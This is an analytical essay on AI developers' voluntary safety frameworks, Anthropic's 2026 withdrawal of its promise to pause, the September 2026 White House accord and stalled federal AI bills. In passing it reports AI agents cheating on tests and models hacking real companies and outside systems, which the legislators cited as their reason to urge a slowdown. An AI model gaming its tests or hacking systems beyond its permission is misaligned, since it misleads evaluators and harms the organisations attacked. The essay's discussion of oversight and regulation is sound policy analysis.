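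Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the commitments in twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent. Most developers could therefore have promised far more using only practices already in those frameworks.

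All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. The AI standards specialist had criticized Anthropic's first policy for the same weakness. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Commitments this vague are hard to break, so a clean record of compliance would do little to rebut the charge of safety-washing.

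The most recent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI got a D, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the experts founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, so the panel may be stricter than average. But Stelling and colleagues also ranked Anthropic first using a different method.

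Z.ai (Zhipu.ai on the Seoul list) and Mistral each promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. In July 2026 the institute was still urging both to publish a full one. Mistral objected that the ratings penalise open models, whose users can add their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Relying on users to add controls may be a reasonable approach to safety, but it does not explain why Mistral promised a framework and then failed to publish one.

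Among the original Seoul signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly met the deadline, because they already had frameworks when they signed. Seven others had published a framework by the end of 2025, though not necessarily on time. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), described a last-minute rush, with frameworks appearing over the previous two days and more expected the next morning. At least some companies seem to have written a framework because of the deadline.

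### A tripwire that led to protections

Anthropic's early policies grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the tripwire for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which no law required at the time, are the clearest case of a developer carrying out the "then" half of an if-then commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the main ones. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen for dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and it maintains extra security controls.

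Painter adds that, in his experience, such policies lead companies to put more staff and money into security and safety than they otherwise would, because managers can see that missing protections might delay a new model. METR helped invent these policies and advises companies on them, so he is not neutral, but the ASL-3 case fits his account.

Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, days before applying it. Even before the change, the standard did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is plausible, but because the change came so late, outsiders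 cannot easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

That March, Anthropic had also dropped a related promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It now considered this too complex, because dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. It added new tripwires in the same revision, so it had not stopped planning ahead. But the sceptic in the 2023 dialogue had called the unwritten fourth level an IOU. Anthropic removed the deadline for defining that level's tests two months before its models needed level three.

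### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The duty did not depend on what other companies were doing.

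Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 protections among its own plans. The stricter requirements for more dangerous models are among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on its competitors.

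| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
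| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

None of these promises covers a close race against a competitor with weak protections. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every close competitor, and no other company's framework earned more than a C+ in July.

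Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. It argues that total risk depends on all developers, so if one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

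This argument is strongest when a paused developer's competitors would quickly build the same thing, and weaker when the developer's own model would add to the danger, for example because criminals could steal it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages developers to loosen them further. Every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and none will pause if they all do.

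Anthropic offered more disclosure in return. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, to have outsiders review some of them, and to commission a roughly annual check on whether it had followed its own procedures. It also promised a public list of safety goals, although these are "not hard commitments". Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's models, but they have fewer firm commitments to hold the company to. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

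### Escape clauses

The people who designed if-then commitments foresaw the problem of reckless competitors. Karnofsky suggested in his primer that early commitments could include an escape clause, allowing a developer to stop following them if a competitor that ignored them was close to building more capable models. Painter described a similar clause in METR's original proposal, which allowed a developer to continue if it thought the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. The developer would then have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real.

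Under a clause of this kind, a company can break its promise only by announcing that voluntary action no longer works, which gives legislators the developer's own statement as grounds for regulation. Painter noted that some companies' policies contained similar language, but that nobody had worked out what "advocating for state intervention" would require.

Anthropic's 2026 revision resembles the early use of an escape clause. The company removed the duty before any competitor had forced it to, so there was no emergency to report. It did argue for regulation in general terms, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

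OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises depend on competitors a year earlier. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it warned that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI's provision is closer to METR's proposal than Google DeepMind's warning is, although it does not require OpenAI to ask for government intervention.

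Some revisions broadened the frameworks. Google DeepMind, for instance, extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and models used only inside the company. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that all three companies, along with Meta, had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. It is also unclear who could enforce a pause at some of these companies. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

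Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure their risk against their competitors'. A company that weakened its safeguards would then give others a reason to weaken theirs. Binding rules could prevent this by setting a minimum that does not depend on what competitors do.

### The critics' reply

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

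The criticism reached a much wider public in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares on the stock market. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026), the center's announcement cited the dropped promise to pause.

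More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Connor Leahy, who had warned in 2023 that companies were using responsible scaling policies for safety-washing, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

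Anthropic published the text of its February revision and explained the changes, so "quietly" is unfair. The word better fits some smaller revisions, since Zhu found that companies often fail to mention material changes to their frameworks. Some signatories also have ties to a competitor, xAI, whose own framework got a D in July. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was an adviser to the company when it signed the Seoul commitments.

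The strongest safety-washing charge, that the promises were empty from the start, is hard to reconcile with the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic spent money on and kept in its new policy. The record better supports the narrower charge that Anthropic won trust by promising to stop, then withdrew the promise before keeping it became expensive. People who joined, funded or praised Anthropic because of that promise have reason to feel misled, even if it was sincere in 2023.

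### Whether weakened promises led legislators to act

A broken promise is an argument for regulation because it shows that companies will not restrain themselves for long. Senator Scott Wiener had already warned during the debate over SB 1047 that promises might not last, and in 2025 he described SB 53 as making the companies' voluntary commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

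No legislator appears to have publicly cited the revisions that weakened commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a reason to pass a law. On 3 September 2026, five of the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws urged AI companies to slow down. Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026) cites recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies as their reason. The legislators wanted the companies to reach an agreement that third parties would verify, but stressed that it would not replace state, federal or international action, according to the California State Senate.

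Four US senators demanded action in late November, after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models were unsafe to release. Mark Kelly called for "safeguards and independent examiners" inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. The statements quoted in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) refer to the danger and the employees' alarm. The passage quoted from Sanders does not mention that Anthropic had once promised to pause by itself.

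Legislators seem to respond more to incidents and insider warnings than to changes in company policy, as the common-cause hypothesis predicts. This pattern resembles Kolcava's finding that an accusation of greenwashing did little to increase public support for regulation. A hack at a company is also more likely to make the news than a revision to a long, technical framework. Legislators may still have had the weakened promises in mind, but there is little public evidence that they did.

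The companies themselves have made the case for law more directly. Anthropic attributed its revision partly to a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. That claim is a convenient excuse for a company that wants to keep going, but if it is true, a promise to pause cannot substitute for law for long, because the company will withdraw it when competition becomes intense.

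Under the substitution hypothesis, companies should promise less once the threat of law recedes. The timing of Anthropic's revision only partly fits this. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but California's law had just taken effect and New York's governor had signed one. Competition explains the change at least as well as a weaker threat of regulation does.

### Whether enforceable promises become less ambitious

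Anthropic revised its commitments eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which raises the question of whether the law's fines led the company to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. That uncertainty gives a cautious lawyer another reason to remove firm language.

But the law is probably not the main cause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their promises in early 2025, before SB 53 passed, and Stelling and colleagues found weakened commitments before it took effect. The law's maximum fine is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026. A lawsuit or a damaged reputation could cost much more, but companies faced those risks before SB 53.

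Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so it is uncertain whether the state could have used that law to enforce the promise to pause. If other companies do the same, they can make ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and legally safer ones in the document the law requires. The law would then do less to discourage ambitious promises, but the state could also enforce less of what companies promise. The voluntary policy might still have some legal force if California wins its case against OpenAI.

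Legal deadlines may have improved the documents in some respects. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All except xAI also weakened their promises to pause. Requiring companies to describe their precautions seems to produce longer descriptions, but it does not stop them from removing the most demanding precaution.

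A legislature could avoid rewarding vague promises by setting a minimum for everyone, such as requiring every developer to state how much risk it accepts and appoint someone with the authority to stop a release. A company would then gain nothing by deleting these commitments from its framework. If the minimum included only practices that at least one company has already adopted, it might go as high as the 54 percent score that Stelling and colleagues calculated.

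That approach has a drawback too. If legislators always made the most ambitious promise binding on every developer, developers might hesitate to make ambitious promises, and their competitors would press them not to. A developer that wanted to burden its competitors might instead promise more. Legislators could reduce both effects by basing the minimum on practices that several companies already follow and leaving companies free to exceed it.

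## The White House accord of September 2026 and the stalled federal bills

Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks. Presidents Joe Biden, in July 2023, and Donald Trump, in September 2026, instead asked companies for voluntary promises. Biden issued a binding rule three months later. Trump opposed new rules at the time of his request, and on the day the companies signed, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have created some.

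### The 2023 commitments and Biden's executive order

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises included testing models internally and externally before release, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and protecting unreleased model weights.

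When the Biden administration announced these promises, it also said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation with both parties. It did not present the promises as an alternative to law. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers report on the largest models they trained, including how they were protecting the weights and what their safety tests had found.

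Part of a voluntary promise became a legal duty in about three months, much faster than in any of the older industries. This seems to support the stepping-stone argument, but the administration had already planned the order when it announced the promises, so both may have come from the same policy. The order also required developers only to report their test results, not to act on them. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it.

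Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had campaigned on doing so and did not need the companies' commitments as an excuse. An act of Congress would have been harder to undo, because repealing it takes another act. The commitments may have made such an act seem less urgent in 2023 and 2024, since lobbyists fighting SB 1047 presented them as part of a federal response. However, different parties controlled the House and the Senate in those years, which is enough to explain why little passed.

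### Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress can preempt state laws by passing federal laws that conflict with them or by forbidding states to regulate a subject. A president generally cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order left the laws in place, but he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

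Later proposals combined preemption with federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also codify existing programmes, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

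In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. According to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Most of these requirements already appear in some company frameworks or state laws, so the bill would largely codify them at the national level.

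A law of this kind could strengthen regulation in one state and weaken it in another. National audits would be a new requirement for developers that only have to comply with California's law, but a uniform national standard might remove the power New York has given a regulator to write further rules. If Congress overrode state laws for three years from January 2027, and the override covered Illinois's law, it would block the first two years of that state's audits, which are due to start in January 2028.

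The worst outcome for supporters of binding rules would be for Congress to preempt state laws and leave only voluntary promises in their place. No federal statute currently overrides the laws on safety frameworks in California, New York and Illinois, and a voluntary agreement with the White House cannot override them either.

### Congress in September 2026

By September, disclosures that AI models had hacked real organisations had made federal legislation more urgent. Members of Congress were more willing to regulate but had no quick route to a law, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). They had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). In *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), U.S. Representative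 Lori Trahan reported that she and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately.

The most important negotiation was in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Early on 29 September, hours before Trump met the executives, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that these talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two sides had not agreed on a text, so the committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session between the November elections and the new Congress in January.

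A day earlier, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged Congress and Trump unlikely to act on the dangers of AI. The only measure it thought Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a relatively toothless one on the cost of electricity for AI. Because both reports were written without knowledge of the coming accord, they are useful evidence that whatever stopped Congress from legislating before the elections was already stopping it on 28 September.

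### What the companies signed

On 29 September Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a page of commitments. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new term for AI in general, but the text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of review that the companies agreed to set up:

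1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company, who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed.

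The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They face no penalty for ignoring any of these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord goes further than some binding laws. California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, but the companies have now promised outside audits everywhere. The board committee also addresses a real weakness, since an internal team can do little if executives ignore it. A committee that hears from the team directly could overrule those executives. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

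The accord has no tripwires, meaning capabilities that would oblige a company to act. It calls for companies to monitor what their models can do but includes no promise to delay a model. It is therefore voluntary self-regulation but not an if-then commitment. All six signatories had already published safety frameworks with tripwires that could stop a release, so the White House could have asked them to put those promises in a common text, but it did not.

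The accord is therefore limited evidence about the effect of if-then commitments. If it weakened the case for a federal law, it did so through a general promise of good management, which companies could have made without the idea of if-then commitments.

### The bill that failed the same day

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected. Unanimous consent skips debate and a recorded vote, and any senator can block it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

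The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Its main terms, reported in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), differ from the accord's mostly in how much they would involve the government.

| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | A federal AI Safety Board |
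| Who examines a model | The company and an outside auditor or evaluator | The board, with access at least 45 days before release |
| Who hears about problems | A committee of the company's own board | The government, within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

A developer would have had to give the board access to its model for 45 days before release, but that requirement would not by itself have given the board a veto, as a licensing requirement would. The access would have let officials find a danger before the public was exposed to it, which none of the state laws does.

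### Signs that the accord took the place of legislation

The response of Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, is the best evidence for substitution. After the White House meeting, he resisted calls for regulation and did not commit to any bill. When asked about legislation, he pointed to the companies' promises, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, praising a "statement of principles" from the industry and its layers of internal and external review instead of describing what a law might contain. Johnson has more influence than most legislators because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach a vote in the House.

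Trump and David Sacks, who advises him on AI, described the accord in similar terms. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and, when reporters asked why anyone should trust them to regulate themselves, called them "outstanding people". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu concludes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the industry's worst series of safety failures so far.

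The accord also looks like action by a whole industry, the feature that mattered most in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, where it made government officials less supportive of a strict law. The six signatories include the developers of the best-known American models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, and a busy legislator could easily conclude that the whole industry had agreed.

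Yet Johnson gave other reasons for not legislating. He told reporters that technical progress had made the House's earlier report on AI policy obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Both problems predated the accord. Johnson may have already decided not to legislate and used the industry's principles to make that decision sound more responsible.

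### Why the accord probably did not stop Warner's bill

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. He did not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on his own bill with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

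Cruz had favoured preemption for about two years, so his objection to the patchwork was not a new excuse. He would very probably have objected even if the companies had signed nothing. He could still have had unstated reasons, and a senator who opposes regulation can always find fault with a particular bill.

One objection was enough to block the bill, so its failure also does not show how many senators opposed it, as a vote would have. Warner told the Senate that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called that day for compulsory testing of models before release. A majority might have supported some version of the bill, or the broad agreement that Congress should act could have broken down once senators had to decide about state laws.

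Trump also opposed new AI rules before the accord. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for the federal legislation that the president "continues to oppose". This closely resembles Lyon's model, in which a government seeks voluntary agreements because politics has already ruled out something stronger. The accord would then result from the lack of a federal law rather than cause it.

A legislator who dropped support for a bill after the companies signed would be better evidence of substitution, but none of the members quoted on 29 September did so. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor of Warner's bill, became more insistent, asking whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

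The accord could still harm later bills. Every opponent can now cite a document signed by Trump's fiercest critics in the industry as well as his allies. The accord did not cause a delay in September, but it will have caused one if senators in the next round of talks ask for time to see whether the four layers work.

### Signs that it could lead to a law

The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is a much weaker threat than the European Commission's warnings to carmakers and internet platforms, which named a deadline or promised a review. The accord sets no date for deciding whether to codify its steps and does not define failure. Judging by the older industries, a threat this vague is unlikely to produce a law on its own.

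Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". Neither remark commits a company to supporting a law, since the next step could be another voluntary agreement.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, came closer to the stepping-stone argument. He wanted to bring the industry together, find out which "self-imposed regs" companies thought they could work under, and perhaps develop a form of certification. He expected state legislatures to learn from the process. Karnofsky had described roughly this sequence two years earlier.

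Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, argued for Warner's bill by citing the incidents that companies had disclosed and the steps some had taken to reduce the risks. Supporters of SB 1047 had used companies' promises in a similar way.

Outside Congress, the accord pleased people who prefer self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. People who support voluntary codes for their own sake are unlikely to treat this one as preparation for a law.

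### What developers asked for in 2026

The companies' public positions on regulation in 2026 were more mixed than we would expect if they had signed the accord to prevent it. Amodei argued in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that voluntary action was not enough because some companies would not take part. He wanted to begin with transparency laws and add narrower rules if the evidence of danger became stronger. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thought that slowing down would require regulators' help.

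OpenAI's record is less consistent. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. In 2026 the company supported audits in Illinois and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Neither position would require government approval before a release, so OpenAI could hold both without returning to its 2023 view.

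On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and nobody would pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

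Unlike the September accord, this proposal is structured as an if-then commitment. Its tripwire is a general level of ability rather than a particular danger such as help with biological weapons, and it would apply to every developer that joined. A shared limit would address the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. But developers could still refuse to join or leave unless a law or treaty made the limit binding.

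OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This could give legislators something definite to limit, as grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre did for cars. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan doubted that it would work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that developers would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that can make a model more capable without improving its score. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

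### The charge that companies want rules that suit them

Critics doubt that these proposals show a real wish for regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, which the public bears. On this view, companies call for regulation in general but support the specific laws that burden them least.

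Several of their positions fit that description. A single national standard is cheaper to follow than several state laws, and OpenAI has preferred one since at least 2024. Audits of whether a company follows its own framework let the company decide what the framework requires. OpenAI's November proposal used a measure that its chief scientist had suggested and on which the company was then publishing its own results.

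The companies' political spending has gone to opposing sides. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group formed in 2025 that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and supports candidates who favour lighter national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Developers would have little reason to spend this way if they all wanted the same convenient law. Anthropic's donation does not prove that it is acting against its interests, because it could expect to gain from stronger rules if it already followed them, as the efficient firm does in Denicolò's model.

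One version of the charge, that leading companies use regulation to burden smaller rivals, fits the federal bills poorly. The FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers, and one of its sponsors, Scott Franklin of Florida, stressed that it would cover only a handful of companies. Its main benefit to those companies would be relief from state laws.

A rule can suit a company and still protect the public, much as Arco's cleaner petrol suited Arco. It is more useful to ask how a company responds to a bill that would give someone else the final decision. Warner's bill came closer to doing that than the Illinois law, because a federal board would have set the technical standards and examined models before release. Supporting such a bill would be much better evidence that a developer accepts regulation than publishing an essay or signing an agreement without penalties.

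### The bills after the November elections

Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing his bill and expected Congress not to return until after the elections on 3 November. The Democrats won and will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith writes that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. At the start of December, the federal standard was still only a possibility.

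Supporters have little time left in this Congress. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will then lose his committee chairmanship to a Democrat, which removes one obstacle. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need Republican support.

The bills will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump's position has been hard to predict. In early November he said he did not mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

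The most likely federal law may therefore be a compromise in which Republicans accept audits and incident reports and Democrats accept some limit on state laws. The accord could make it easier for Republicans to accept those requirements, because six companies have already agreed to outside audits and would find it awkward to call them unworkable. It could also reduce what Democrats can demand in return for limiting state laws, if Republicans argue that a law need only codify the four layers. The companies' promises would then have influenced the law's contents without determining whether it passed.
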